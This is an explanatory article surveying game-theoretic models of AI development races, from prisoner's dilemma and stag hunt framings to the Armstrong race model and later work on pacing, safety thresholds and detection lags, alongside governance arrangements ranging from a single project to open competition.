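# Game-theoretic models of AI development and deployment between centralisation and competition

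## The range from one project to open competition, and the games used to study it

Game-theoretic models of AI development treat the companies and governments that build advanced AI as players in a game, meaning that each one's result depends on what the others do. For example, a laboratory that spends six extra months on safety testing may lose its market unless its rivals also wait, in which case it loses little. Researchers use these models to work out which arrangements for building and releasing AI are likely to arise, which would last, and which would break down once a player found it profitable to leave.

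A *configuration* is a combination of who develops advanced AI, who deploys it (sells access to it, builds it into products or publishes it), and what rules or agreements bind them. Under *centralisation*, one national or international project controls frontier development, which is work on the most capable systems. Under *open competition*, many independent developers build and release AI without common limits. An *intermediate configuration* is anything between those two.

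### Who develops and who deploys

The online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a single range, from a global authority that controls the only superintelligent system and polices everyone else to a loose network of people, organisations and AI agents that cooperates through shared protocols and norms. A handful of nationalised projects would fall somewhere in the middle. A single range is rather coarse, because development and deployment can be centralised to different degrees. A single developer can supply thousands of distributors, and a government can let twenty developers work while deciding what any of them may sell. It helps to count separately how many parties develop frontier systems independently and how many can deploy them on their own terms.

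| Arrangement | Who develops | Who deploys | What binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | One national or international body | That body, or users it approves | Law, or control of the computing power that rivals would need |
| One developer, many distributors | One firm or project | Many firms that buy access | Contracts and the host country's law |
| A coalition with outsiders | The members jointly | Members, with limited access for outsiders | A treaty, plus terms for outsiders |
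| A few rivals who pace together | A few firms or states | Each for itself | Mutual restraint, with no authority above them |
| A few rivals under common rules | A few firms or states | Each for itself, within legal limits | A regulator or an enforced agreement |
| Open competition | Many | Anyone | No common limits |

A single project could arise without nationalisation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the US Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over the distribution of essential materials and services. A government that used it to monopolise computing power would in effect ban frontier training runs everywhere else in the country. Experts disagree about whether a President could do this, especially without Congress or the courts.

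*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes two of the other arrangements. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any economically useful task a person can.) In one version, a single publicly traded company with shareholders around the world leads development and may buy up its competitors. It chooses what to sell, to whom, at what price and on what conditions, but the host government can block a product it thinks unsafe. In the other version, several such companies compete under government rules, which is closer to the current situation. Bostrom notes that when there are several companies, if one declines to build something harmful but profitable, another may build it.

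The split between development and deployment is clearest in a coalition. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a founding group of the US, four close allies and several countries that the chip supply chain depends on. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would contract its own training out to one or more companies. Outsiders that agreed to stop training frontier models would get a share of the equity and cheap, restricted access to the models over a network, but not the models themselves. Outsiders that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The US would hold 52% of the votes, but deployment decisions would need the support of two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The note says that many of its specifics are surely wrong. Its historical model is Intelsat, the jointly owned satellite organisation.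 Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN because the main uses of AGI will probably be commercial.

In the remaining case, rivals *pace* together, advancing the capability frontier no faster than safety work advances. They have no regulator to punish cheating, so the arrangement lasts only while each rival prefers to keep to it. Whether that is plausible depends on their incentives, which game theory can describe formally.

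### Players, payoffs and three small games

A game has two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and payoffs. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a strategy specifies what a player does every time it has to choose, and the payoffs record how the player values each outcome. A player may value anything, such as profit, national survival or being first. A *best reply* is the strategy with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which every player is playing a best reply, so none gains by changing its own strategy alone. A strategy is *dominant* if it is the best reply to everything the others might do. Most of the models assume that players cannot make enforceable promises, but the theory of coalitions relaxes this assumption.

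In a model with two identical developers, each can hold back or *race*, which means developing as fast as possible at some cost in safety. A developer's payoff is usually written as R (reward) if both hold back, T (temptation) if it races alone, S (the sucker's payoff) if it holds back alone, and P (punishment) if both race. The order of these four payoffs, from highest to lowest, determines which game the developers are playing.

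In a *prisoner's dilemma*, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Racing is each developer's dominant strategy, yet both prefer joint restraint to the joint race that results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in 1950, and Albert Tucker later came up with the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess.

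The *stag hunt* is named after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. In this game, R is the highest payoff and S the lowest, with T and P in between. Restraint is the best reply to restraint, and racing is the best reply to racing, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Both players prefer mutual restraint.

*Chicken* models two drivers heading straight for each other. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, so each player prefers to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. In each of the game's two pure-strategy equilibria, one player races and the other holds back.

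### One example, three games

Suppose two developers each get 3 if both hold back. If one races alone, it gets 5 − d and the other gets 1 − d. If both race, each gets 2 − d. Here d is the expected loss from catastrophe, which is its probability times the harm it would do. A 10% chance of losing 10 and a 1% chance of losing 100 both make d equal to 1. Both developers bear this loss if either races, since a catastrophe would harm more than the company or country that caused it.

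| Case | Both hold back (R) | Racing alone (T) | Holding back alone (S) | Both race (P) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| d = 3 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | Stag hunt |
| d = 1.5, each racer adds its own risk | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Chicken |

With d = 1, racing yields 4 rather than 3 against a rival that holds back, and 1 rather than 0 against a rival that races, so racing is better either way. With d = 3, racing alone yields 2 rather than 3, so a developer that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. If the rival races, the developer still does better by racing, because it gets −1 rather than −2. The change comes at d = 2, where the payoff from racing alone, 5 − d, falls to 3, the same as when both hold back.

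The stag hunt depends on the assumption that once one developer is racing, the other adds no danger by joining in, and so may as well compete for the prize. If each racer instead adds a risk of its own, joint racing has a payoff of 2 − 2d. At d = 1.5, a developer still gains by racing if the other holds back, but if the other races, joining in yields −1 and holding back yields −0.5, so the game is chicken. Above d = 2, holding back is dominant and the dilemma disappears. Real risks presumably overlap in part. If the payoff from joint racing is 2 − 1.5d, the game changes at d = 2 from a prisoner's dilemma directly to one where both hold back, without becoming a stag hunt or chicken.

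An estimate of the danger is therefore not enough to identify the game, which also depends on how the players themselves value winning and catastrophe. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes much the same calculation with a chance of catastrophe in place of d. If players think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, its game turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt at a 10% chance; if they think the two are equally large, the chance has to reach 50%. The essay assumes that only the winner's system can cause the disaster. Its author grants in the comments that if a loser's system can cause one too, joint restraint can become the only equilibrium over the whole upper part of the range. A commenter argues that a leader who expects advanced AI to save them from ageing and death may value winning very highly, which pushes the game back towards the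 prisoner's dilemma.

The period over which payoffs are counted also matters. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs for a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Two unsafe players do better in that round than two safe ones, which makes it a *deadlock*. But risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Safety is therefore better for both once the chance of disaster passes about 13%, even though the unsafe move remains tempting in every round.

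Small changes can turn one game into another, so confident claims that AI "is" a prisoner's dilemma deserve some suspicion. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match the entries in a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard two-player games. The model classified 604 of the 1,612 entries as involving several actors responding to one another, and matched those to an average of three games each. The instructions encouraged multiple matches, which may have raised the average, but a verbal description of a risk is evidently not enough to determine the payoffs.

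The same distinctions apply more loosely when there are more than two developers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the payoffs from cooperating and defecting as the share of others who cooperate rises. Restraint is the better choice in many-player chicken when few others show it, and in a many-player stag hunt when most others do. The entry also describes a case, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a lone holdout from general disarmament can leave everyone else worse off than if nobody had disarmed. People who fear that a single secret AI project could overpower the rest are worried about this case.

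### Prediction and recommendation

An equilibrium is a candidate prediction, not necessarily a good outcome, even for the players. At d = 1 the model predicts that both developers race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds the same kind of gap in a one-shot game between the US and China, where mutual sabotage is the equilibrium although mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth. Advice that is sound for either developer alone, such as racing at d = 1, can therefore be bad for the pair.

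Judging which outcome is best also requires a standard from outside the game. In the chicken example, a lone racer gets 3.5 and so prefers that outcome to joint restraint. Ranking the two outcomes requires a further principle, such as maximising the total payoff or protecting the worse-off player. Cobben and colleagues found that such principles mostly agree across their six games and disagree only in chicken. All of these principles count only the players' payoffs. A catastrophe would also harm the rest of the world, but those losses enter the calculation only if a player cares about them.

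Outcomes are also hard to predict when a game has several equilibria, which can happen when each player's best reply depends on what it expects the other to do. In the stag hunt, a developer holds back if it expects restraint and races if it expects a race, so either expectation proves correct if both developers share it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two friends who favour different coffee shops but would rather be together. Meeting at either shop is stable, and the theory does not predict which they will choose. The choice depends on something outside the payoffs, such as past experience, a conversation beforehand, or a feature that makes one outcome stand out (Thomas Schelling called this a focal point).

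In the stag hunt version of the example, the trust needed for restraint can be calculated. A developer does better by holding back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 1/(d − 1), which is one half at d = 3 and one quarter at d = 5. A developer that considers its rival equally likely to race or hold back would therefore race when d is between 2 and 3 and hold back when d is above 3. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this logic to argue that checks on a treaty against superintelligence could be far from perfect and still work. They tie the required trust to the gap between joint restraint and joint racing. In the example, the required trust falls as d rises because the lone racer's payoff falls. A danger that hurt only developers who held back alone would raise it.

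In Chicken, players may randomise, and at d = 1.5 there is a third equilibrium in which each races half the time. The outcome each player likes least, in which both race, then occurs a quarter of the time.

The games also point towards different configurations. In the prisoner's dilemma at d = 1, racing gains a developer exactly 1 whatever its rival does, so a penalty of more than 1 would make pacing dominant if it were certain to be imposed. A few rivals could therefore pace under common rules even if they could not do so on trust alone. In the stag hunt, developers will pace without a penalty if each is confident enough that the other will too. Without intervention, chicken tends towards one developer racing while its rival stands aside, which is close to centralisation even though nobody has agreed to it.

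## One-shot race models: how the number of rivals affects safety

In the games described so far, a developer either holds back or races. In one-shot race models, any number of developers each choose how cautious to be, once and at the same time. These models can therefore be used to examine whether danger grows as more developers join, which is important to the case for centralisation. Most imply that it does, but one implies that danger is greatest with two rivals and falls as more join. The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe.

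### The Armstrong model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model on which much of the later work builds. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because their systems never run.

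A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter e, called *enmity*, is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad to it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

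The remaining quantity, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, any team can overtake any other this way, while if µ is 4, a weak team usually cannot.

### How careful the leader can be

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader would prefer complete safety, but the second team might then win by taking fewer precautions. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety at which the second team has no reason to overtake it.

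If the leader chooses s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Letting the leader win is at least as good when

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3. It already expects a payoff of 0.3, half of the leader's 0.6 safety level, if the leader wins, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the lead grows to 0.5 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety.

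The most capable team wins in all of these cases. Its rival makes the outcome more dangerous just by being close behind.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

The overall risk is an average over all possible leads. When the capabilities of n teams fall at random between 0 and µ, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1). That is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five, so adding teams usually makes the race closer and the winner less careful.

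Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). With more rivals, each team's precautions are less likely to matter, so it chooses a lower safety level.

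If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk. The formulas for the three cases give the following chances of disaster, first for two teams and then for five.

| µ | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0%, 60% | 56%, 72% | 42%, 67% |
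| 2 | 0.5 | 0%, 20% | 19%, 44% | 23%, 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0%, 60% | 33%, 67% | 42%, 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0%, 0% | 5%, 4% | 12%, 27% |

Risk rises with enmity and falls as capability becomes more important (higher µ). Adding teams usually raises risk, but when teams know only their own capability and µ is 4, five teams are slightly safer than two. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more rivals.

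The race is never less safe when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, which is true information that does harm by spreading. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the conditions. At µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, knowing everyone's is safer, because some teams discover that they have a comfortable lead. When µ is larger, it is safer for teams to know only their own.

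Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. But the model is bound to favour a merger into a single project. A team with no rivals loses nothing by taking complete precautions (s = 1), and the model assumes these always work, so a single project carries no risk. The calculation measures the danger that competition adds and leaves out the ways a single project might fail or abuse its position.

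### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more *decisive*, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

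*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier draft by the same researchers, analyses the case of two developers. A developer that leads by a gap g wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a gap of 0.1, the leader wins 62% of the time at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. The Armstrong model is the limit as m goes to infinity.

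Knowing a rival's capability then has opposite effects, because developers that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners. In the draft's simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, full information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above about 6. In less decisive races it was safer, because developers that were far apart became much more careful. As in the Armstrong model, ignorance of all capabilities was never the more dangerous condition.

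Whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer depends partly on how AI progresses. The draft suggests that if developers can reach advanced AI by applying known methods with more computing power, the race is likely to be decisive, and hiding capabilities would reduce the risk. If there are many possible routes and nobody knows which will work, sharing information about capabilities is safer, assuming developers believe what their rivals disclose.

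The draft also relaxes the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Suppose that neither developer knows its own capability, the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, and enmity is 1. Each developer then chooses half the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted (unless the cap of 1 applies). Part of the effect of its caution now comes when its rival wins, and at this level of enmity it places no value on that outcome. Laggards, who tend to be less careful, also contribute more to the total danger.

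### Why a third rival could make the race safer

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, goes further by assuming that the least careful developer determines the danger for everyone. Each of N developers decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest for a prize, but also more likely to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe gives every developer a payoff of −1, victory is worth π, and defeat without a catastrophe is worth 0. The parameter α measures how strongly the contest favours the developer with the most powerful technology.

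In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restriction, because any developer stricter than the loosest one could relax its rules to match it and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. Whether a given level can last depends on the developer that most wants to win, since it has the most to gain from loosening further.

Polborn works out an example in which the danger rises in proportion to looseness. In the safest equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe is

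1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)].

Suppose each developer values the prize at a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, so that π = 0.1. At α = 3, the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.7% with two developers to 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. At α = 30, developers accept a higher chance of catastrophe for the same prize, 42% with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

Polborn's results differ from Armstrong's because the two models treat the harm from carelessness differently. In the Armstrong model's no-information case, a team's corner-cutting can do harm only if that team wins, so each of five teams largely disregards the danger it creates. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the others endangers everyone, itself included, whether or not it wins. This danger stays almost the same as the number of developers grows, while a small advantage is less likely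 to win a contest against many rivals than against one.

Polborn's assumption seems closer to a market where several firms deploy comparable systems, any of which could cause the disaster. Armstrong's fits better if the first system prevents all the others from running.

This is still a weak argument for open competition. In Polborn's model too, a single developer would be safer than two, because it has no contest to win. His comparison also assumes that the most eager developer wants the prize equally badly whatever the number of rivals, but a larger field is more likely to include someone who wants it badly. At α = 3, five developers face an 8.5% chance of catastrophe if one of them has a π of 0.2, compared with 6.7% for two developers at 0.1. These figures describe only the safest equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible, because one careful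 developer cannot reduce the danger the others have created, and this is the only equilibrium if α is high enough.

### The cost of entering

All of these models take the number of rivals as given. But a developer must spend heavily to compete, so the number of rivals depends on the contest. In an *all-pay contest*, every entrant pays for its own effort and at most one wins the main prize.

Two teams compete for a prize worth 1. A team that invests x while its rival invests y wins with probability ax/(b + x + y), where a is the highest chance its technology allows and b is the difficulty of the research. Each unit of investment costs c. If each team wants the greatest possible chance of winning without expecting to lose money, it will keep investing until its expected prize just covers its costs, which happens when the two teams' total investment reaches a/c − b.

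The team with the higher break-even total drives the other out. If a = 0.8 and b = 2 for both teams, and costs are 0.1 for the first and 0.16 for the second, their break-even totals are 6 and 3. The first team invests 6, has a 60% chance of success and breaks even. The second would lose money on any investment, so it stays out. With more teams, only those tied for the highest break-even total can take part.

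The result depends on the first team being willing to spend all of its expected gains on winning. If it instead maximises profit, it invests 1.875, and the second team finds it worthwhile to invest 1.125. Two teams then enter instead of one, but total investment is lower and the chance that either succeeds falls from 60% to 48%, so the number of competitors is a poor guide to how hard they are racing.

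An intermediate prize, for an AI that is advanced but not dominant, increases investment. Suppose this prize is worth half the main one and a team's chance of winning it is at most 20%. The break-even totals then rise to 7 and about 3.6. The first team invests more, the second still stays out, and the chance of a dominant AI rises from 60% to 62%. A government that offered such a prize to keep the field small would therefore also bring the dangerous technology closer.

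A tax on the winner has the opposite effect. A 50% tax cuts the first team's investment from 6 to 2, and at 75% nobody invests. The government could tax safer systems less, but it would need to judge safety and tax every serious competitor, including those abroad. Teams in this model do not choose how safe to be. The model helps to explain why few teams might compete, but another model is needed to estimate the danger they pose.

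### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

Their result on the number of firms is the opposite of Polborn's earlier one, although he is an author of both. If the same resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. The comparison isolates the effect of dividing an industry, because total resources stay the same. A new entrant that brings its own money and computing power also increases the total.

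The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

In an invented example, AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 10, and a safe AGI is worth 2 to the firm that builds it. A firm that builds AGI expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6. If a rival will build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out expects −3, while one that enters with an even chance of finishing first expects −2.3. So the firm enters, although both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

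*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar argument about when to deploy. The expected catastrophe is the same in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision, however large it is. It does not cancel out if each racer adds a risk of its own, as in the chicken example. With the numbers above, the firm would stay out if its entry raised the chance of disaster from 30% to more than about 36%. A smaller increase would deter the firm if the potential loss were larger.

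Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the critical market size. Extra resources make disaster less likely when there are few firms, because they can spend on safety as well as speed, and more likely when the number of firms is above the critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

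Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation through mergers can improve welfare in some environments. Commitments can also help. If one firm credibly promises to go more slowly and spend more on safety, its rivals slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In a game of chicken, by contrast, one player's restraint encourages the other to race. The promise must be credible because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly go back to racing. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support industry-wide regulation out of self-interest, because common limits relieve it of the pressure to keep up.

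A public project can also reduce risk, even though it adds a competitor, if it puts safety ahead of speed. It can offer a safer route to AGI and induce private firms to be more careful. A public project that mainly aimed to win would lack that advantage.

### What a single simultaneous choice leaves out

The percentages above depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as enmity and decisiveness, so they are not forecasts of the risk from AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and focuses on estimating its size.

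Developers in a one-shot model also cannot respond to one another, so a firm cannot slow down on condition that its rival does the same, or speed up again if the rival cheats. Armstrong and colleagues describe a gradual race to the bottom, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others, but they calculate only where it ends. Polborn notes that if developers in his model chose one after another rather than at the same time, only the safest equilibrium would remain.

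In a one-shot model, safety research cannot catch up while developers wait, which removes one of the main reasons to pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms choose their speed at every date while the level of capability that is safe keeps rising. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model, although it can reduce the danger in the Armstrong model.

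## Races over time: when rivals hold each other back

In a race over time, developers can respond to each other. In some models, rivals can slow down without any agreement, while in others they deploy systems even though they expect to lose by doing so. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about the danger a developer faces if it slows down.

### Patent races

Economists worked out many of the basic ideas in the 1980s using models of firms racing for a patent. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out. A firm that is sure to stay behind gives up rather than spend money on a prize it cannot win, and the race turns into a monopoly. Competition can survive if the firm behind can *leapfrog* the leader,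 for example through a lucky discovery.

In a related group of models, firms choose when to act. Waiting lets a firm learn more before it spends money it cannot recover, but a rival may act first. Fear of this *preemption* can make a firm act earlier than it would like. The firm may also have to guess how much progress its rival has made. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models this problem by letting each firm's progress be private and change over time.

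The loser of a patent race misses the prize and wastes its investment. Models of AI races add the risk of a disaster that would harm both the winner and the loser.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds such a disaster to a race between two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A firm that develops at speed g keeps pace with the threshold, while a firm that races outpaces it.

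A disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) rises or stays constant as the frontier moves further from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

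Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without risk. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β, which is faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but a disaster may end them. The *effective hazard* expresses this danger as a single number, the constant hazard rate that would make racing forever worth exactly what it is worth under the changing one. Both firms prefer pacing if the effective hazard is above

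(1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium. Each firm does better when both race than when both pace, and whatever its rival does, a firm can do at least that well by racing.

A higher cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing from full speed to g, the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α in its own profits, and its rival's progress is the same either way. In return, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. This is worthwhile if the effective hazard is above

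(1 − g)α.

Above this second cutoff, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Between the two cutoffs, both are.

In the paper's worked example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which allows both equilibria. The table also applies the formulas to a lower and a higher hazard. Each payoff is a firm's expected profit, discounted at a rate of 3, as a multiple of its initial profit rate. The last two payoffs are for a leader that is at the safety threshold, 0.1 units of capability ahead of its rival, and paces until the rival catches up.

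| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader waits, then both pace | Leader waits, then both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.370 | 0.379 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 | Pacing only |

### Why a leader may wait for its rival

A leader that races from the start gets the payoff in the "both race" column, which is 0.345 at a hazard of 0.9. If it waits and its rival then paces alongside it, it gets 0.370, so giving up its lead leaves it better off. If it waits and the rival keeps racing, it gets only 0.340, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. The situation resembles a stag hunt. On these figures, the leader should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to pace after catching up.

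At a hazard of 1.2, the leader does better by waiting even if the race then resumes (0.322 against 0.313), so it does not need to trust its rival. At a hazard of 0.4, it does worse by waiting, whether or not the race resumes.

Even in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. It has good reason to hurry, because the longer it takes, the less attractive waiting is for the leader. If the leader is already above the safety threshold, it may race a little further before pausing. In all these cases, successful pacing ends with two equally advanced developers. A monopoly on frontier AI would be unstable here if a follower were close behind, because the leader would choose to let it catch up.

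The firms can also sustain pacing without a regulator by using a *grim trigger*, where each firm paces until either one stops pacing, and then both race forever. If the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, this works exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing, so it has the same lower cutoff.

Pacing also depends on how far the race has gone. Existing systems above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so in a long pause the firms would lose growth and still be unsafe for some time. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, two equally capable firms would pause only if the frontier were within about 0.06 units of safety, a distance that racing firms would cover in an eighth of the time they need to gain one unit of capability. If the frontier were further from safety than that, they would race forever, even though they would have paced had they started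 at the threshold.

Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces the extra growth from racing, and the second effect is stronger. Even when safety research is almost as fast as development, though, racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard rises slowly enough and in proportion to how far development is ahead of safety.

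The firms do not always want the safest path. When they are patient enough relative to the growth in their profits, there can be an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

### Hidden progress and late detection

So far we have assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, developers have unreleased internal models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. In the model, only deployed systems earn profits, create danger and reveal how far a firm has come.

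A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. The rival will then race too, but it cannot close the gap. At low hazards, pacing fails even without a lag. At intermediate hazards, it survives only if the lag is below a limit. At high hazards, it survives a lag of any length, because a breakaway is too dangerous to be profitable even if the rival never catches up.

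In the example with a constant hazard, the firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 0.09 units of time if the hazard is 0.6, and up to about 0.61 if it is 0.9. Firms that want to pace would therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. The paper suggests doing this through an evaluator inside the company, such as the independent organisation METR.

Faster detection is not always enough. An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart and that the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the hazard exceeds the proportional gain in profit from its own progress. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the other keeps adding to the danger.

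In the main numerical example, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, firms discount the future at 10% a year, and the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. Racing is harder to stop when the technology is less dangerous. At a hazard of 0.55 a year, an average delay of more than six years is enough to make racing forever an equilibrium.

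The results are worse when firms do not trust each other. A modest improvement in monitoring could then destroy cooperation that a larger improvement would support. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, there is one equilibrium in which willing firms stop at once and another in which they race forever. Once the average detection time falls below about 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival would soon follow.

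### Deploying early at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concerns the last step of a race, when two players are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π, the system is safe and worth V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each player H. The two payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)H − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)H.

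The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)H, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison and the player prefers to lead once V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π]. The player expects a net gain only if V is above [I + (1 − π)H]/[(1 − S)π]. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a player deploys although it expects a loss.

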